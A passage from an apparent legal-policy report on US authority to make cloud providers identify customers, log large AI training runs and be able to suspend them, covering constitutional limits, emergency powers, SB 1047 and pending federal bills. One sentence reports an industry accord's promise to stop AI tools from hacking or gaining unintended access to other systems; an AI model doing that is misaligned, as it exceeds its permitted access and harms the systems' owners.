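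### The Fourth Amendment: keeping records and handing them over

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court considered duties much like those in the test case. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and Treasury regulations required banks to record who held each account, copy many checks over $100, and report cash transactions above $10,000. Depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a bank keeping records under government orders was seizing them for the government.

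The Court disagreed, holding that keeping the records was neither a search nor a seizure because they stayed with the bank until officials obtained them through existing legal process. It also noted that banks were parties to the transactions and that many had kept such records voluntarily. The Court upheld the cash-reporting requirement as a reasonable demand on the banks, but did not decide whether it violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors claimed to have made a cash transaction large enough to be reported.

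A cloud provider is likewise a party to the rental and already measures use for billing, so a duty to log chips and hours is close to what the Court upheld. A duty to find out what a customer's model is for would be harder to defend on this basis, because the Court accepted that a bank does not know the background to its customers' payments. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, also warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, and the majority of only six included both of them.

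In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles law that required hotels to keep guest information for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to object beforehand, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. A business must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before being penalized for refusing.

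The Court has relaxed this requirement for a few closely regulated industries. The digital rights group EFF notes that the majority counted only four: selling alcohol, selling guns, mining, and running automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify in *Patel*, so cloud computing almost certainly would not either. A rule giving BIS inspectors immediate access to providers' logs would fail under *Patel*, but BIS could fix it fairly easily by using subpoenas that a provider can contest.

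Regular reports fall between the two cases. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on everyone offering short-term rentals. The judge thought the law probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights, largely because it demanded so much data about so many people without suspicion of wrongdoing. A report covering only runs above 10^26 operations would be far narrower, and in that respect closer to the reports banks file under the $10,000 threshold rule.

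Customers may have rights of their own. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that depositors had no protected interest in their banks' records, because they had shared the information with the banks. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this "third-party doctrine" by holding that police had conducted a search when they obtained a phone company's records of a customer's movements.

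In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to location data that Google stored for its users. Justice Kagan compared this data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. That comparison strengthens cloud customers' privacy claims over their code, training data and weights. It gives less support to claims over records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, which resemble bank records and reveal little about anyone's private life.

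### The First Amendment: facts and opinions

A law that makes a company publish or report something compels it to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests that courts may apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
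- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. It allows a duty to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, provided that the duty is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

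California's training-data law is an early test for AI. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a summary of the data behind their models, including its sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

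The Ninth Circuit had just ruled on a similar dispute about climate reports. On November 9, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel found that the state probably could not make them report emissions from suppliers and customers, which it called "diffuse third-party conduct". It also found a second law, on climate-related financial risk, probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) attributes this to the predictions and value judgments the law would have required from companies. These rulings were preliminary, so the state can still try to prove its case.

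A challenger could argue that a customer's training run is also third-party conduct, but a provider can account for it much more easily than a manufacturer can for its suppliers' emissions, because the run takes place on the provider's own machines under a contract it signed. The number of chips and the dates are also facts. The 2024 cloud proposal would have been more vulnerable because it required providers to predict which models could aid malicious cyber activity. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations avoids the need for that prediction.

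Confidential reports are harder to defend as commercial speech. Judge Bernal counted California's summaries as commercial speech because buyers could use them, but a confidential report to BIS would not inform any buyer. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports on risks to children even though the state would have kept them confidential. The government's best answer is that those reports called for opinions, while businesses have long filed factual reports with regulators. In a case about Oregon's drug-price reports, the Ninth Circuit (2025) classified product-specific economic information as commercial speech. A short factual report on computing use would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, particularly if the government could show a real security need.

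Publishing the reports would strengthen the commercial-speech argument but expose trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that xAI also claims the California law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Confidential treatment, which the DPA already offers, makes that claim much weaker.

### Building a capability without using it

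Installing a suspension mechanism does not "divulge" a record under the Stored Communications Act or search a customer's files, because an unused mechanism discloses nothing. Requiring one probably does not compel speech either. In a March 2026 case about Uber and Seattle's limits on deactivating app-based workers' accounts, the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that a law regulating conduct does not become a speech law merely because it requires a written notice. The provider's main remaining constitutional complaint is cost, and in *Shultz* the Court spent little time on the banks' complaint about cost.

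The provider could reply that writing software is speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write code to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI withdrew its request before a court ruled on the argument. The argument would be weaker against a rule that specified a result and let providers choose or buy their own tools.

A detection capability is harder to separate from its use because it runs continuously. If it only measures chips and hours, *Shultz* is a good precedent for requiring it. If the government required providers to scan code or data, the scan could itself be a search. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests that private railroads gave their crews under federal rules, although it upheld the tests as reasonable.

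Civil-liberties advocates object that once a capability exists, it is usually used. Google received its first warrant for the location data of everyone near a crime scene in 2016, according to *Chatrie*. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved the data onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A capability duty would prevent a cloud provider from making the same choice. A mechanism built to stop dangerous training runs could also be used to enforce sanctions, collect debts or punish a company that had displeased the government.

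Attackers can also use an oversight capability. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's, by activating wiretap functions in the network's switches that Vodafone was not using. The Salt Typhoon attack later exposed American wiretap records in a similar way.

This objection is stronger as policy than as constitutional law. In *Shultz*, the Court called fears about how officials might later use bank records premature. A court would not hear similar fears about a shutdown system until the provider had already built it, so Congress would have to consider the danger before imposing the duty. Congress could reduce the privacy risk by requiring providers to log only the chips and hours used in the largest runs, but that would not protect a shutdown mechanism from saboteurs.

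### Which obstacles a new statute would remove

| Obstacle | Effect of a new statute |
|---|---|
| The Stored Communications Act's ban on giving customer records to the government | Removes it, if Congress writes an express exception |
| The lack of any process for obtaining records of a lawful training run | Removes it, if Congress creates one |
| A provider's right to object before it faces a penalty | Remains, but Congress can satisfy it by providing for review |
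| Customers' Fourth Amendment protection for code, data and weights | Remains, so officials would generally still need a warrant |
| First Amendment limits on compelled opinions and predictions | Remain, but Congress can avoid most of them by requiring only facts |
| Claims for compensation over trade secrets | Remain, though confidentiality makes them weaker |
| Misuse of the capability, or an attack on it | Remains, and safeguards can only reduce the risk |

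## The argument that lasting duties need new legislation

A new act of Congress could supply authority that IEEPA, the DPA and ECRA lack, and could remove some of the privacy obstacles to compute oversight. It could also create a lasting capability duty. Even where existing law supports such a duty, the duty may end before anyone has built the capability.

### Seven ways a duty can end

A duty is durable if it is likely to stay in force, and the government is likely to go on enforcing it, for as long as companies need to build the capability and use it. A duty can end in seven ways:

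| How the duty ends | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of an order | The President, in a day | Executive Order 14110, after less than 15 months |
| Expiry of an emergency | Nobody, because it ends unless the President renews it | None yet among the compute measures |
| Sunset date | Nobody, because the law ends unless Congress extends it | Most of the DPA, in September 2025 |
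| Rescission of a rule or ruling | The agency | The FCC's network-security ruling, in November 2025 |
| Non-enforcement | The agency or the Attorney General | The AI Diffusion Rule, from May 2025 |
| Defeat in court | A judge, once somebody sues | The IEEPA tariffs, in February 2026 |
| Repeal | Congress, normally with the President's signature | The 1979 export control act, in 2018 |

A duty in a permanent statute can still end through non-enforcement, defeat in court or repeal. A BIS rule under IEEPA can end in the same ways, but not through a sunset date.

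### The argument in four steps

1. An oversight capability takes years and a lot of money to build.
2. Companies will make that investment only if they expect the duty to last.
3. Duties that rest on presidential orders, emergencies or expiring statutes can end quickly.
4. Therefore a lasting capability duty needs an act of Congress.

The third step does not fully support the conclusion, because it covers only how soon a duty could end, and companies care about how long it will probably last. The argument also assumes that a duty set by an act of Congress would last longer.

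### What takes years to build

CALEA's general deadline came almost six years after Congress passed the law, but carriers had to change switching equipment across a national telephone network. Much of the test case requires less work. BIS planned to give providers about a year to set up customer identification, which mostly takes staff and the kind of software banks already use. Reporting a training run takes even less work once the provider knows about the run.

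Providers could compile a rough log of runs from billing records at little cost, but detecting runs that have been disguised or split up would take new research.

Some suspensions are also harder than others. Providers can already cut off a customer who does not pay. Cutting off only some users is harder, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it could not block only its foreign users. It would take substantial engineering work to stop one training run spread over many accounts while preserving the customer's work and keeping saboteurs away from the controls.

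### When companies invest

A company may build a capability to meet a duty it doubts will last, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a detection system costs $30 million, and a provider that rents out $100 million of computing time without one risks a maximum penalty of $200 million under IEEPA. If the provider thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying that penalty, its expected loss is $50 million, so building the system is cheaper. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the expected loss falls to $20 million and waiting is cheaper.

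Most US sanctions programs rest on IEEPA emergencies that the President must renew every year, yet large banks run elaborate systems to check payments against the sanctions lists. A company that waits for an emergency to end instead of complying also takes a risk, because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 preserves penalties for violations committed before the emergency ended.

Uncertainty about how long a duty will last probably has more effect on the quality of what companies build, because a provider that expects it to end soon has little reason to pay for research on disguised training runs.

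### Seventeen years of export controls without an export statute

The history of export controls is hard to reconcile with the argument. Congress created a peacetime licensing system in 1949 and deliberately kept it temporary. In 1977 a House committee refused to make the export act permanent because it wanted to review the law periodically. It added that the President could use IEEPA to continue the regulations if the act lapsed. By 2003, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*, the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA) had lapsed six times, for periods of five days to six years.

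The Export Administration Act's longest lapse began on August 20, 2001. Three days earlier, President George W. Bush had signed Executive Order 13222, treating the coming lapse as a national emergency and directing Commerce to keep enforcing the export regulations. The Senate passed a replacement 85 to 14 that September, but the House version stalled after two committees amended it (Fergusson, *The Export Administration Act*, 2003). Presidents of both parties renewed the emergency every year, and ECRA replaced the act in August 2018.

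Licensing continued on a large scale. BIS reviewed 21,213 applications worth about $72 billion in fiscal year 2008, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. Commerce had even reorganized the whole set of regulations in 1996, during an earlier lapse.

Courts generally accepted the arrangement. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, conclude that the outcome seems to have depended on whether IEEPA itself gave the President the disputed power.

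The Wisconsin Project, a group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, asked Commerce for export license records from a period when the EAA had lapsed. Commerce refused, citing the act's confidentiality clause. The Freedom of Information Act allows this kind of refusal only if a statute exempts the records, and the clause had expired with the rest of the EAA. The D.C. Circuit still ruled 2–1 for Commerce. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that Congress had always wanted this information protected and had passed IEEPA knowing that Presidents filled such gaps by executive order. Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, arguing that a President cannot "by the stroke of a pen" turn an expired law back into a statute.

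Commerce lost on a narrower point in the D.C. Circuit's *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010). Commerce had fined Micei, a Macedonian company, $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years over transactions in 2003. It told Micei to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the EAA had provided. The court held that it had no jurisdiction, because that provision had expired and IEEPA does not let the President give a court jurisdiction. It sent Micei's challenge to a district court and left the penalty in place. The court still treated IEEPA as the authority for the export regulations.

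Enforcement became harder during the gap:

- **Policing.** BIS agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy US marshals to work as law enforcement officers.
- **Penalties.** Until March 2006, the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA was $11,000 per violation, while the EAA had allowed $120,000 for national security violations. Congress raised the IEEPA figure to $50,000 in 2006 and $250,000 in 2007.
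- **Court review.** The EAA had shielded most export decisions from judicial review, and IEEPA did not.
- **Confidentiality.** IEEPA has no explicit clause protecting license applications, which left Commerce open to the Wisconsin Project's lawsuit.
- **Boycotts.** IEEPA does not expressly authorize rules against joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries, though Bush (2003), in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency*, told Congress that Commerce was still enforcing them.

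A government fact sheet on a bill to renew the EAA, *The Export Enforcement Act of 2007*, described BIS investigations as "severely hampered" and said prosecutors were sometimes reluctant to bring criminal charges under such a complicated set of authorities. The EAA stayed lapsed for another eleven years.

### How long emergencies last

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, which requires only a brief notice. The oldest one still in force is the emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared on November 14, 1979. President Trump extended it for the 47th time on November 3, 2026, because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", as the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) states.

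Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the President's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress then switched to a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so ending an emergency against the President's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The act also requires both houses to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but Lawfare's *Emergencies Without End* points out that they do not.

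As of January 2024, Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force. Casey and colleagues found that these emergencies often last nearly a decade. If an emergency had a one-in-ten chance of ending each year, it would have a 59 percent chance of lasting five years (0.9^5) and a 35 percent chance of lasting ten. Those odds are reasonable for a provider setting up identity checks, but poor for a project that takes as long as CALEA's implementation did.

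For the cloud proposal, the emergency was not the weak point, since it has outlasted BIS's work on the customer-identification rule.

Export licensing also had advantages that a new compute duty would lack. Congress had maintained the system for half a century, and a House committee had endorsed using IEEPA to continue it. Exporters mostly had to apply for licenses, which takes far less investment than installing new equipment. Successive Presidents wanted export controls, whereas President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Emergency powers can therefore sustain a duty while both parties support it, but they do little to stop a President from revoking it if the parties disagree.

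### Statutes can fail too

An agency can narrow a statute until it covers very little. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, a duty much like customer identification. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025, though Congress had not changed the act, the Treasury used its exemption power to excuse every company formed in the United States, nearly all of the roughly 32 million companies it had expected to cover.

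A President can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that instruction several times. The Attorney General assured technology companies in writing that they had incurred no liability. Courts rarely order an agency to enforce a law, so a statutory duty on cloud providers could also go unenforced.

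Advances in technology can also make a statute obsolete. The United States once set its export threshold for powerful computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. For one group of countries, the government raised the threshold from 2,000 in 1995 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 95-fold increase. BIS then replaced the measure in 2006. Congress had required a report and a 60-day wait before each new threshold took effect. If Congress wrote a figure such as 10^26 operations into a statute and did not let an agency adjust it, every change would require another act.

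A company that ignores an unenforced statute takes a bigger risk than one that stops complying with a revoked order. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term, so the next administration can still act on violations that its predecessor did not pursue. But once a President lawfully revokes a duty, later non-compliance breaks no law.

### Voluntary accords and federal contracts

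The vice president made clear that the Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). If companies will accept oversight by agreement, a mandate may be unnecessary.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors on assessing whether AI systems work as intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary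 safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* explains that it creates no legally binding rules. No one can sue a company simply for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but only if the promise was specific and mattered to consumers. Trump also said he might create a 10-person board to police AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The President would need authority from a statute to do that.

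The accord would do little for compute oversight even if every signer kept to it. Basu does not list Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest cloud compute providers, among the signers. The reported commitments concern the companies' own AI systems, not what customers train on rented chips.

In March 2026, Amazon and Microsoft signed another non-binding agreement, a White House pledge to cover their data centers' electricity costs, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department for evaluation, as giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. But a company is freer to share its own model than its customers' records, because disclosing those records would generally require the customers' consent under the Stored Communications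 Act. Customers who refused could move to a provider outside the accord.

Federal contracts have more force because a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The government already imposes capability duties this way through FedRAMP, a program that sets security and monitoring requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies. FedRAMP began in 2011 on executive authority, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. However, its requirements protect government data and do not make providers monitor their commercial customers.

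The President's main power over contract terms comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which aims to make government purchasing economical and efficient. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors because they were closely enough connected to that aim. In 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts found the connection too weak for a vaccine mandate covering contractors' employees. Contract terms must also comply with other federal laws. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers, because labor law gave employers the right to replace them.

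By these standards, the government could readily require a provider to log training runs on computing power the government rents. To require logs of every customer's runs, it would have to show how the logs would improve federal purchasing, and a demand to see them would face restrictions under the Stored Communications Act. The terms would bind only contractors, and a later President could drop them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that the government can use its buying power to seek fewer safeguards.

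### Where the argument holds

The argument is weak for duties to identify customers. Providers can set up checks fairly quickly, and IEEPA emergencies usually last long enough to make the effort worthwhile. For American customers, the obstacle is IEEPA's limited scope rather than how long its emergencies last.

Durability matters even less for reporting. A report remains useful even if the duty ends a year later, although the government would no longer learn about later runs. The Stored Communications Act and the doubtful fit between the DPA and safety testing are stronger reasons for a new reporting statute.

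For detection, the argument holds only where providers need new technology. They are unlikely to fund years of work on detecting disguised runs unless they expect the government to keep requiring detection or customers to pay for it.

The argument is most convincing for a precise and secure way to suspend training runs. Such a system is expensive, earns the provider nothing and must be working before an emergency. A provider would have good reason to delay building it under an order that the next President might revoke. An act of Congress would make waiting riskier, but if the act let an agency exempt providers freely, the duty could disappear as easily as the duty to report company owners did.

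## What new legislation has been proposed and what it would need to say

Congress appears never to have voted on a bill that would require cloud compute providers to detect large training runs or be able to stop them. The closest attempt was a California bill with a shutdown duty, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. The federal bills mostly deal with foreign customers, AI developers or chips.

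### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly addressed companies that develop AI models. One section added duties for operators of large "computing clusters", which the bill defined by the same speed and network figures as Executive Order 14110. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", generally one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

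The operator would have had to adopt written policies and procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and do so again before each later use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
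- "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the machines the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties covered both American and foreign customers. They would have met most of part (a) of the test case, which is identifying customers, and the half of part (d) that concerns the capability to suspend runs. The bill did less for part (b), because it only required operators to judge what a prospective customer intended, which is much easier than measuring a run. For part (c), the bill required no regular reports, so the attorney general would have had to request the information.

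An analysis for the California Assembly described the shutdown capability as one of the bill's "know your customer" requirements, although it required engineering and the others were mostly paperwork. The bill left some doubt about how much engineering was needed, because it told operators to implement "policies and procedures" to implement the capability. An operator with good written procedures but poor technical controls could have argued that it had complied. CALEA is stricter because carriers must ensure that their equipment can do what the act requires.

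SB 1047 also did not say who could order a shutdown. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a violation, for instance by a developer that started training without a safety protocol. But no official could have ordered an operator to shut down a customer who had broken no rule. The Stored Communications Act would also have restricted the state's access to customer records, because its ban on giving those records to the government covers state governments. The bill deferred to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so the attorney general would probably have needed a subpoena for some of the records.

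The fines for cluster operators would have been small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

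### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill used a model's size and cost to determine whom to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

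CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto of SB 1047 and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, had called it the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get. He stressed that it was aimed at few companies, namely those spending at least $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, and those renting out very large clusters.

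Newsom mentioned compute providers only when describing the bill, and he did not object to their duties. His criticism of size thresholds also applies less to them. A provider can count the chips a customer uses, but it can't see whether the customer's model will end up advising doctors or writing advertisements. Any law that relies on providers therefore has to use something close to a compute threshold.

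Two later state laws place duties on large AI developers but none on companies that rent out computing power. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar requirements.

Another state could still try, unless Congress passes a law that overrides, or preempts, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law preempting them. Under his order, the draft was to exempt state laws on AI computing and data center infrastructure. That exception was probably meant for matters such as siting, but a state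 could argue that it also covers duties on data center operators. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, and Congress appears not to have passed a general preemption law as of early December 2026.

### The federal bills

Five bills are close enough to compute oversight to be worth comparing. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS license foreigners' use of chips in American data centers.

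| Bill | Who would be bound | Main duties | Administrator | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 | IaaS providers, chip sellers, owners of large data centers, AI developers | Identify foreign customers; report large data centers; test models before release | A new office in the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | Defunct |
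| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Submit models and information for government testing | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | No reported action since referral to a Senate committee |
| Chip Security Act | Companies that export advanced chips or move them abroad | Secure the chips with a means of detecting illegal diversion | Commerce Department | Probably ECRA's penalties | Expected in the annual defense bill |
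| AI Overwatch Act | Chip sellers; remote access by Chinese AI companies | Stop selling the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months | Commerce Department | Probably ECRA's penalties | Expected in the annual defense bill |

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA lists it as defunct. It is the only one of the four bills that names IaaS providers. It would have required them to collect each foreign customer's name, internet address, ownership and where it would use the service. They would also have had to identify and report potential customers or transactions that could threaten national security, much as banks report suspicious payments. Owners of data centers above 10^20 operations per second would have had to report each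 site's location and owner.

Romney's bill would have given much of BIS's 2024 cloud proposal a stronger legal basis, but it kept the proposal's main limit, which was that it covered only foreign customers. IEEPA confines BIS to foreign interests, whereas Congress can also regulate American customers, and the sponsors chose to leave them out. The bill would not have required providers to log training runs or to be able to suspend them. Its findings recorded Senate testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from advanced models. A company challenging a new rule issued under an older statute could quote that line, though testimony about risks in general is weak evidence of what any particular statute authorizes.

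The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would impose no immediate duties on cloud providers. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they complied. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. This is closer to part (b) than anything in Romney's bill, but it only requires the department to make proposals. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the September 2025 referral as the bill's latest action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

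### A capability duty for chips

The Chip Security Act contains the clearest capability duty of the federal bills, though that duty applies to exported chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, and estimates that implementing it would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

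The bill's earlier draft specified a method, while the later one specifies a result, which is a useful change and matches how CALEA treats carriers. The version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism for verifying a chip's location, using technology that was feasible when the act passed. The text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

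The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia and AMD, strongly opposes the bill. It argued that a rush to mandate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" would undermine trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same article reported that Nvidia had already developed technology that could meet some of the requirements. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

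The bill's location checks would not reveal what a chip is computing. They could show that 20,000 chips had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a training run was under way in Virginia. The bill is still a helpful precedent because it would show that Congress can write an explicit capability duty for AI hardware.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often attach other measures to it. By mid-July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) had reported that the Senate version would include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Senator Jim Banks announced that he had secured the inclusion of the AI Overwatch Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). China objected that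 the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the combined text, so its contents could still change.

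The AI Overwatch Act's provision on remote access matters most for cloud providers. According to Faisal, it targets Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. If it becomes law, it could give the November 2026 BIS rule firmer support, particularly where an operator changes customers without moving any chips. It would not clearly cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, and nothing reported about it concerns American customers.

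### What a compute statute would need to say

Even if the defense bill passes with all three measures, most of the test case will still lack clear authority. A statute modeled on CALEA would need six provisions.

1. **A duty stated as a result.** The act could say that a covered provider must ensure it is able to identify its large customers, recognize and log training runs above a threshold, and suspend a specified run without disrupting other customers. Like CALEA, it should stop officials from dictating the design. It would also have to cover developers' own data centers.

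2. **A named agency with power to make rules.** Since *Loper Bright*, an agency can't count on courts to accept its reading of a vague phrase. Congress should list the choices it is leaving to the agency, such as what a log must contain and how much error is acceptable. It should also limit exemptions, because the Treasury used a broad exemption power to excuse nearly every company from reporting its owners.

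3. **A way to update thresholds.** If the 20,000-chip customer in the earlier example used B200s at the same share of their maximum speed, its run would pass 10^26 operations in about 64 days instead of 145. A fixed number would therefore cover more ordinary customers with each generation of chips.

4. **Enforcement that a large company would notice.** CALEA's maximum fine is too small for this purpose. The $1 million a day in Romney's bill would come to $145 million over the same 145-day run. CALEA's requirement that a judge first find compliance reasonably achievable is worth copying.

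5. **An exception to the Stored Communications Act.** Romney's bill told providers to report risky transactions but did not amend the ban on giving customer records to the government. A careful exception would list the facts that providers may report, such as the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated operations. It would leave out code, training data and model weights.

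6. **A separate legal process for using the capability.** The act would have to say who may order a suspension, on what grounds and for how long.

Existing drafts handle the third provision differently. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the model threshold every year, and the old figure would have stayed in force until it did. Under Romney's bill, Commerce would only have recommended changes to Congress every two years. Under the Hawley bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Congress has trouble extending the DPA on time, so it is poorly suited to making regular technical updates. SB 1047's method is better, and Congress could set upper and lower limits on the threshold to answer the objection that it had delegated too much.

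The sixth provision is the hardest to write. CALEA could rely on the Wiretap Act, but no equivalent law defines when a training run is dangerous enough to stop. Romney's bill and the Hawley bill would let the government block a model's release, but neither expressly lets an official halt its training. Congress would have to choose the grounds for doing so. It could fairly easily justify stopping a run by a sanctioned company or a thief using stolen model weights. Stopping a lawful American developer because an official feared its model might become dangerous would be far more controversial, and a judge would have little basis for reviewing the decision.

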